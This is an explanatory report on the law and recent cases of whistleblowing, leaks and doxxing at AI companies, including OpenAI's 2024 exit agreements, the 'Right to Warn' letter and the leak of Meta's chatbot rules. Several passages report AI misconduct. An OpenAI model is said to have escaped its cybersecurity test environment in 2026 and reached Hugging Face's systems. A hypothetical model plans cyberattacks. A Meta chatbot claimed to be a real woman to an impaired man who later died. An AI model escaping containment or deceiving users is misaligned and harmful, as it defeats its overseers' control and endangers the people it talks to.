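# Whistleblowing and leaks at AI companies, and the legal risks of publishing employees' personal information

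## Whistleblowing, leaking and doxxing: what the words mean and where the law starts

Whistleblowing at an AI company means that someone who works there reports wrongdoing or danger that outsiders would struggle to see. It drew wide attention in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was telling departing staff they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed away the right to criticise the company. Since then, insiders at several large developers have gone to authorities, passed documents to reporters, resigned in public and talked to outside testers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the usual argument for wanting such people to speak, which is that the people who helped to build a new model are often the only ones who can identify its risks.

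Some of these disclosures have also exposed personal details of staff, as have some attacks on the industry by people who never worked in it. Different laws apply to revealing what a company does and revealing where its employees live, so a person can comply with one set of laws while breaking the other.

### What the words mean

A whistleblower is a person with inside access who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An example is a tester who finds that her manager altered a model's safety scores before sending them to a government agency, and tells the agency. Everyday usage is looser. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the public generally applies the word to anyone who takes evidence of illegal or unethical conduct to the authorities or the press, while each statute defines it more narrowly.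 *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, from POGO, a group that monitors the US government, also counts anonymous sources.

A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the motive. An engineer who sends a journalist the price and launch date of an unannounced model has leaked, but few people would call that whistleblowing.

In a public resignation, someone quits and publicly explains why. A researcher might leave and publish an essay arguing that her employer is building systems it cannot control, without revealing anything confidential. She can no longer be fired, so much of her remaining risk comes from the contracts she signed.

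Doxxing means publishing someone's identifying or contact details without consent, typically exposing them to harassment or harm. An activist who posts an engineer's home address because of where the engineer works is doxxing the engineer, and needs no inside access to do it. Legal definitions vary. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, limits the word to intentional, public exposure. It describes doxxing as a tactic used against whistleblowers and notes that whistleblower laws generally do not cover it.

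One post can be all of these. A researcher might announce online that he has quit, attach a screenshot of an internal chat in which managers approve a model that failed a safety test, and forget to crop out the mobile numbers of two junior colleagues. He would have resigned in public and leaked a company record. Many readers would call him a whistleblower, though a court might well not. Even a good reason for publishing the chat would not justify publishing his colleagues' numbers without their consent, which is doxxing under the broad definition but perhaps not under the Ombuds' definition, because he did not mean to do it.

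### Who receives the report

Whistleblower statutes bar retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm that an employer imposes because of a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on its content, its recipient and what the person making it believed. Protection is usually strongest for disclosures made inside the company, somewhat weaker for those made to a public authority, and much weaker for those made to the press or the public.

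Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were auditors at Boeing who checked the computer controls behind the company's financial reporting. From February 2007 they complained to management about pressure to give good ratings, and about outside contractors who both designed and audited the controls. Later that year both men talked to a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Tides forwarded internal emails and documents to her. The article ran in July. Boeing, which had been monitoring their work computers, dismissed them that autumn for breaking its rules on releasing information. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain frauds and securities violations.

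The auditors lost. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Silverman (2011) treated the Act's list of recipients as complete: federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or others at the company with power to investigate. The auditors had argued that a newspaper story may "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator. Silverman replied that this reasoning would cover a disclosure to virtually anyone. The court declined to consider whether a different clause of the Act might cover the press, because the auditors had not relied on it. Under this ruling, an auditor could lose his job for sending a reporter the same concerns that the Act would protect him for raising with a manager.

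The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to protect reports to people with authority to remedy the wrong, and a newspaper has no such authority. For AI, the need for secrecy is probably the stronger reason. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company acquire a rival's technical secrets by hiring the right employee. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Both risks are lower when an employee reports confidentially to an agency.

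The legally safest recipient of a report may be the least useful. Specialists told GAO that employers can often monitor employees' communications and find evidence of a report, and one said that some organisations staff their reporting channels with someone known to retaliate.

Statutes also differ in where protection starts. The three below are the most useful to compare. Only the first two can help someone at a private AI company. The third, the Whistleblower Protection Act, applies only to federal civil servants and covers most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

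| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (main clause) | California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees of publicly traded companies | Public and private employees in California | Most federal civil servants |
| Subject of the report | Specified frauds and securities violations | Violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Violations of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
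| Inside the organisation | Supervisor, or a person with power to investigate | Supervisor, or an employee with power to investigate or correct | Protected |
| Public authority | Federal agencies and Congress | Government and law enforcement agencies, and public inquiries | Protected |
| Press or public | Not protected | Not listed | Protected, unless a law or a national-security order forbids the disclosure |

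External evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models or investigate incidents at AI companies, fit these lists badly because they are neither public agencies nor company employees with the power to correct a violation. A worker who confides in one cannot assume that either of the first two laws applies.

### The American default

Employment in nearly every American state is at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a court-made rule forbids that reason. Whistleblower laws are exceptions to this default. The constitutional right to free speech gives private-sector staff little protection, because it restrains the government rather than private employers.

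No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead legislated by industry, with separate laws for railway workers and food-factory workers, for example. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, enforces the anti-retaliation provisions of more than 20 statutes. Deadlines for complaints vary; the workplace-safety law allows 30 days, and the Whistleblower Protection Act allows three years. Technology workers have no dedicated statute, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes, and must rely on laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley when the facts fit.

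Some gaps in whistleblower protection are surprising. Federal Trade Commission officials told GAO that the commission has no statutory power to protect informants from retaliation, and OSHA has no authority to investigate retaliation over reports to the commission. Yet the commission polices deceptive business practices, so it would be a natural place to report that a company had lied to customers about a model's safety.

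State law offers some protection. California's matters most, because most developers of the leading American models have their headquarters there. *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. It also protects workers whom the employer only suspects of reporting and those who refuse to take part in illegal activity. An employer that retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, on top of other remedies. But the section does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. Where no statute applies, courts in many states will still penalise a dismissal that violates a clearly established public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even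 a lawyer often cannot predict whether a given report will qualify.

Even a worker protected by a good statute must prove the connection between the report and the punishment. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must first show that they made a protected report, that the employer knew of or suspected it, that the employer took unfavourable action, and that the circumstances suggest the report contributed to that action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This test is fairly generous to the employee, but disputes over motive are still hard to settle from outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the dismissal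 to unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Even complaints that end well for the worker seldom produce an official finding of retaliation. Of the 891 complaints that GAO counted as positive outcomes at OSHA in fiscal year 2023, 868 ended in settlements and only 23 in a finding of reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated.

Confidentiality agreements, also called non-disclosure agreements or NDAs, add further restrictions. American courts generally hold competent adults to the contracts they sign. Judges sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but nobody can count on that in advance. The specialists GAO interviewed thought that very broad agreements would probably fail in court but still deter signers, because signers do not know this. Some agreements also require signers to tell the company about any contact with law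 enforcement. Trade commission officials said that potential informants had declined to cooperate, or had held back, because of an NDA. Whistleblowers can also be liable under trade secret law, although a 2016 federal immunity covers confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or lawyers.

### Dangers that break no law

Most of these protections apply only if the employer broke a law or the worker reasonably believed it did. They protect many disclosures about a bank or a railway, because detailed rules govern those businesses. AI developers have worked under far fewer rules, which was a central complaint of the "Right to Warn" letter that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024.

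Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that trains a model that outperforms its competitors. A routine internal test shows that, with some coaxing, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee reports the real results in confidence to a suitable government agency, and the company fires him. Bullock and Arnold doubt that he has any legal recourse. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find some broad criminal law that fits, but when the employee makes his report, it is highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal.

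The false public statements in this story arguably give the employee stronger legal grounds than the danger does. A lie to customers or investors can break existing law, and a Californian who reasonably believed that it did could invoke the state statute. If the company instead says nothing about its test results, or admits them and launches anyway, the employee may have no violation to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may also violate no existing law. The report was written before California enacted SB 53, its 2025 statute on advanced AI, which OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes as protecting certain whistleblowers who disclose potential catastrophic risks.

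A real incident raises the same difficulty. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues described how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, using a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

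Lawmakers already have a model for closing the gap in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which has long covered federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a law. States mostly protect only reports of illegality. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, but Illinois is another, since its statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses such a danger.

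The main objection to a danger standard is that it depends on a forecast. A court can compare an alleged violation with the text of a rule, but people inside the same AI company disagree about which risks are real, and a loose standard might protect a disgruntled employee who takes technical secrets. Protecting only disclosures to officials and the company itself addresses much of the concern about secrets. The word "specific" addresses some of the remaining objection, but it also narrows who is protected. An employee with a failed test result could probably meet the standard, while one who believes that the whole industry is heading for disaster probably could not. Several of the best-known departures from AI companies have been over such beliefs.

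### Four questions for any case

Because the rules vary so much, the label "whistleblower" is a poor guide to a person's legal position. That position depends more on what the person disclosed, to whom, under what duty of secrecy, and whose personal details came out along with it.

The Boeing auditors complained about audit practice, including possible violations of a federal statute, and Sarbanes-Oxley covers complaints of that kind. They went first to managers and then to a newspaper, and they lost their case because they had gone to the newspaper. Their duty of secrecy came from two company policies, one on protecting information and one on dealing with the media, and Boeing cited both when it fired them. An AI researcher may have a duty of secrecy under an employment contract, an exit agreement and trade secret law at the same time.

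The court's decision did not involve anyone's private details. If Tides had forwarded a staff list with home addresses, the people listed might have had their own claims under privacy law or a newer doxxing statute, and his dispute with Boeing over its audits would have been a weak defense.

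## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, an agreement many employers use in which the worker gives up the right to sue, often in return for severance pay. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them from criticising the company, even with public information. The ban had no end date. From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI told staff in the paperwork that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign.

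A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism that a confidentiality agreement allows. Suppose a former engineer reads in a newspaper that her old employer's new chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and writes online that the company should withdraw it. She has kept to her confidentiality agreement, because she revealed nothing secret, but she has broken a non-disparagement clause by criticising the company.

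### How the agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in units of equity, which vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule set by contract. Employees tend to think of vested equity like salary already in the bank, and at OpenAI equity often made up most of their expected earnings.

Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, obtained the incorporation papers of the company that holds this equity. Under those papers, departing employees who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units. Other clauses let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and gave it complete discretion over who could sell units.

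The exit paperwork repeated the 60-day condition and enclosed the release. In a passage that Willison (2024) reprinted, Piper wrote that the release's main terms banned employees for life from criticising OpenAI and also banned them from acknowledging that the agreement existed. An employee who signed and later broke either promise could lose everything they would have lost by refusing to sign. Lay readers disagreed about the scope of another clause, on "non-interference". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, treated it as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business, whereas Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it barred only stealing the company's business relationships.

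The secrecy term made the ban on criticism hard to detect. Former employees who had signed could not explain why they never criticised OpenAI, and outsiders could easily take their silence for approval. The LessWrong post included a spreadsheet that was meant to address this, where former staff could record that they were free to speak. Such a statement is called a "canary", and its absence can suggest that a person is unable to make it truthfully.

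OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. After another former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and instead warned that he might never be able to sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could sell their equity only in tender offers, which the company organised occasionally. Someone excluded from every tender offer would own units worth millions on paper but have no practical way to turn them into cash, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

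Lawyers objected most to what OpenAI offered in return for employees' silence. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was giving people equity they had already earned. The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI made a different offer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in the spring of 2024. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz that collects many of the participants' statements, reports that the company dismissed him just before his first equity would have vested, and offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed. Because he did not yet own the equity, he would at least have been paid for his silence, but he refused the offer.

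It is doubtful that a court would have enforced the releases. Beth Barnes, who signed one when she left OpenAI and later founded the external evaluator METR, says lawyers have since told her that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI might have argued that its incorporation papers had made the equity conditional from the start. The company dropped its threat to former employees' equity before either argument was tested in court, but the threat had already worked for years.

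### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. In a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald, he recalls telling Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He says Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

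His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, most of what he owned. If he signed the release, he would keep the equity, but he could never publicly criticise OpenAI or tell anyone why he was holding back. If he refused, he would lose it after 60 days but would owe the company only the duties he had accepted while working there, including ordinary confidentiality. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the money. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

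He had not signed, so the secrecy term did not bind him and he could describe the paperwork to a reporter. The Decoder credits him with telling Vox about the clauses. Hilton had faced the same choice about a year earlier and had signed, as he put it, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Hilton had left on good terms and had no plans to criticise the company. Almost everyone signed, perhaps because people in that position gave up little by doing so.

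Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented him without charge, later wrote that OpenAI had restored it. When Kokotajlo made his decision in April 2024, he had no reason to expect this and believed he would lose all his equity.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew, and what they withdrew

Vox published its first story on May 17, 2024. The next day Altman posted an apology on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it and never would, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before.

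Piper's second story, on May 22, made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers on April 10, 2023. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) was among the reports that spread the story. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff at a company meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

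Altman may have signed without reading the clauses, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers draft. But at least one former employee thinks he knew about them. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. Markov made the accusation in a declaration filed in April 2025 with a brief by former staff in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and a declaration filed by one side's supporters is not a court's finding.

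On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024). OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also binds the company, and senior people are more likely to have negotiated one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

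Former staff found gaps in OpenAI's release. Some received an email saying only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention that could change. Barnes noted that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, so she could not tell what legal effect an informal email had. OpenAI had freed Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, to criticise the company, but he thought he was still forbidden to mention that the ban had ever existed. He wrote back to ask for permission and got it. Piper was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the clause widely. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the change all told her later that the company had released them.

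OpenAI kept control over sales of its equity. It said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. This was not a promise, and it covered the price but not the amount they could sell. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

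Barnes doubts that the non-disparagement clause was the main thing keeping people quiet. She had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and the money never affected her decisions. She puts more weight on ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person learned at the company, and on the informal power of AI companies, which can become less receptive to a critic's research or make life harder for the critic's friends. OpenAI's retreat on the clause in May 2024 changed neither the confidentiality agreements nor this informal power.

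### Similar clauses at other companies

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

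The difference over equity matters because a departing employee has not yet earned severance, and so loses nothing they already had by turning it down. Even so, a former employee who wrongly thought an unclear secrecy term barred them from speaking would have stayed as quiet as one bound by a clear term. Piper also thought that some of Anthropic's leaders, who had come from OpenAI, probably had mutual non-disparagement agreements with their old employer. If so, the May release did not free them to criticise OpenAI.

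McCandlish's post came after outsiders had begun asking questions, much as OpenAI's reversal came after a news story. Secret clauses are hard for outsiders to detect, so the fact that other developers have not made similar disclosures is weak evidence that they had no such clauses.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four were current OpenAI employees and seven were former ones. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The named signatories included Kokotajlo, Hilton, former Google DeepMind employee Ramana Kumar and current Google DeepMind employee Neel Nanda. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

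The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about how dangerous their systems are and have only weak duties to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, insiders are among the few who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stop insiders from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

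1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risk, and the company will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take such concerns to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
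4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The first principle would have ruled out the agreement that Kokotajlo refused. The fourth went much further, because the signatories were asking companies to voluntarily give up, in some cases, the power to dismiss employees who give company secrets to the press. Companies ordinarily have that power, and Boeing used it to dismiss the auditors.

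Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, publicly told the signatories that the letter was a serious mistake. He supported whistleblower protection in principle, but argued that a leading AI developer's confidential information can be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that the letter would let safety staff release it on their own judgement. He also feared that the letter would undermine an informal bargain that he thought had worked well, under which staff at the leading companies could talk publicly about AI causing a catastrophe, with their bosses' support, if they kept confidential material private. He argued that if safety researchers reserved the right to break that rule, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would lose the access that let them notice problems.

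To address the worry about secrets, the letter's signatories accept that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent body, employees should use it first. They claim the freedom to go straight to the public only while no such process exists. A company that disliked the fourth principle could therefore make it matter much less by carrying out the second.

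That is a fair reply to the charge that the letter would let anyone disclose anything, but it leaves open who decides whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed". If a board hears an employee's objections and launches the model anyway, she may feel the process failed, while the board will think it worked and she lost the argument. The letter provides no neutral judge to settle that dispute. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, backed the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far as written. He suggested that a company might reasonably dismiss someone for revealing secrets but promise not to sue them for damages.

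Amanda Askell of Anthropic offered some evidence against Achiam's prediction about meetings. She replied that colleagues sought out her ethical views before launches, knowing that she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But her experience concerns objections raised inside the company, and Achiam was worried about people who might later repeat outside it what they had heard. Hilton defended the letter by starting from the companies' own promises. OpenAI had published a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, which he thought was well drafted, but if the company rushed the tests, an employee who noticed would have nobody to tell except the company.

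Aschenbrenner's account shows why the signatories wanted an official channel that was also anonymous. He says that after a security incident he sent the board a memo on OpenAI's weak protection against espionage and received a formal warning for it. He says the company later told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers, but he says he had removed the confidential parts. The company has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

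OpenAI responded to the letter by welcoming "rigorous debate" and pointing to its existing channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Google declined to comment. The named signatories do not seem to have suffered professionally. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler have joined Anthropic, and Kokotajlo runs a non-profit, the AI Futures Project. A junior employee might have fared worse, since these researchers were in high demand and most had already left their companies.

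### The complaint to the SEC

Some insiders had meanwhile complained about the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. On July 1, 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, urging the agency to act on the formal complaint against OpenAI. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and reported it on July 13.

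In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements were secret. It also alleged that OpenAI made employees give up the awards the SEC pays for successful tips. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

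The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17. The rule's official text, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communications. The rule makes an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client.

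Unlike the main clause of Sarbanes-Oxley, the rule is not limited to publicly traded companies. Private companies like OpenAI also sell securities to investors, and ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, notes that the SEC has enforced the rule against several private companies. A contract's wording alone can violate the rule. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid a $130,000 penalty, as KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* recounts, although the SEC knew of no employee whom KBR's agreement had stopped from reporting. Penalties have grown since, and J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million in January 2024. Some lawyers argue that the SEC had no authority to adopt the rule, but National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) reports that a federal court in New York rejected that challenge.

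The rule's main limit for AI staff is that it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An employee who believes that OpenAI misled investors about its safety testing can report that to the SEC whatever her contract says. The rule does not protect her if she believes only that a model is dangerous, and it never covers conversations with journalists, external evaluators or the public. Kokotajlo would have faced much the same choice if the SEC had struck down every offending clause in April 2024. He wanted to say publicly that he had lost confidence in the company, and a release that exempted all communication with the SEC could still have forbidden that.

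On August 1, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblowing, asked Altman for the revised contracts and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to speak to federal authorities, and whether they had received it. He set a deadline of August 15. He later sponsored the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, one of several bills that followed the episode.

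The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty or settlement with OpenAI over the agreements. That does not mean it found them lawful, because the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without saying so. OpenAI announced its main changes in May, more than a month before the lawyer's letter to Gensler, so press coverage and staff anger probably did more to bring about the changes than Rule 21F-17 did.

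## The leak of Meta's chatbot rules and the law on taking and publishing documents

OpenAI withdrew its exit clauses within a week of a journalist publishing them. In August 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, deleted several passages from its internal rules for chatbots after a reporter asked about them, before his story appeared.

Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, had seen a copy of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* contains both stories that Horwitz published on August 14.

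### What the rules allowed and how officials reacted

The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also tell someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required the information to be accurate.

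The document stated that its examples were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it is better evidence of what Meta tolerated than of what its chatbots usually said. But Horwitz's second story described a real case in which a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman and given him an address. The rules placed no restriction on chatbots telling users they were real people.

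Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the revised rules. Stone did not explain how an error had got past so many reviewers. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Markey called the inclusion of the passage on children "inexplicable" and again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots.

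The day after the stories appeared, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he told Meta to preserve its records and to produce, by September 19, every version of the rules, its safety reviews and its statements to regulators about protecting minors. On August 25 a coalition of 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and a dozen other AI companies, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they wrote, as quoted by 404 Media (2025). Quartz counted 42 states and two territories among the signatories.

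The stories exposed Meta's conduct but revealed little about its employees. Horwitz did not name the people who had approved the rules, giving only their departments and, in one case, a job title. Hawley asked Meta for the decision-makers' names through a Senate inquiry.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, thought it understandable that Meta had kept the document confidential, but saw a public benefit in the leak because such rulebooks are some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave.

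Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won a 2026 Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta. Their source for the chatbot rules is not publicly known. Reuters said only that it had seen the document, so the source could have been an employee, a contractor or someone else. Meta does not appear to have sued anyone over the leak. An employee identified as the source would have been in a far weaker legal position than Reuters.

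### What the source risked

An employee who gives an internal document to a reporter usually breaches a confidentiality agreement, even if the document contains no trade secret. The employer can dismiss the employee, sue for damages or ask a court to order the document's return. Few people in technology have openly taken that risk. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the first tech whistleblowers to do so. In 2018 he exposed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles.

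A trade secret claim is harder for the company to win. The company must show that the information has economic value because it is secret, and that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. A model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, would easily qualify if the company guarded them. It is less clear that chatbot rules would. A competitor might save some work by copying them, but the leak mostly embarrassed Meta, and trade secret law does not protect companies from embarrassment.

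Leaking a trade secret can also be a crime. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter allows up to ten years in prison for trade secret theft, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who sells model weights to a rival fits that description, but someone who gives a reporter a rulebook for free to expose how a company treats children probably does not. A civil claim does not require proof of the same motive.

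Since 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18, a federal law, has protected some disclosures of trade secrets. Senators Leahy and Grassley proposed it in an amendment, *Immunity from liability for confidential disclosure of a trade secret*. It gives a person immunity under every federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret "in confidence" to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. A separate provision covers secrets in court documents filed under seal.

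A Meta contractor who read the rules and suspected that the company was breaking consumer protection law could have sent the whole document in confidence to a state attorney general without being liable under trade secret law. That immunity would not have covered sending the same file to Reuters, because a reporter is not an official or a lawyer, and giving someone a document to publish is not disclosing it in confidence.

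The statute covers disclosures made to officials "directly or indirectly", but they must be confidential either way. She would therefore probably fail if she argued that she had reached Hawley indirectly through the Reuters story, which he acted on within a day. The Boeing auditors made a similar argument under Sarbanes-Oxley and lost.

The immunity has other gaps. It applies only to trade secret law, so an employer can still try to sue for breach of contract. According to the text on the legal database Lexaris, it does not excuse unlawful ways of getting material, such as breaking into a computer system. It also does not protect a worker who thinks a model is dangerous but does not suspect anyone of breaking the law.

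Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs the use of confidential information, or refer to a company policy that does. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees from that employee in a federal trade secret case, as PolicyRisk explains. The rule also covers contractors and consultants.

### Copying files: Erhart and Niswander

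Employees often copy documents before deciding whom to tell, because a manager can easily deny an allegation made without evidence. Courts then have to weigh the value of exposing wrongdoing against the employer's interest in protecting its files.

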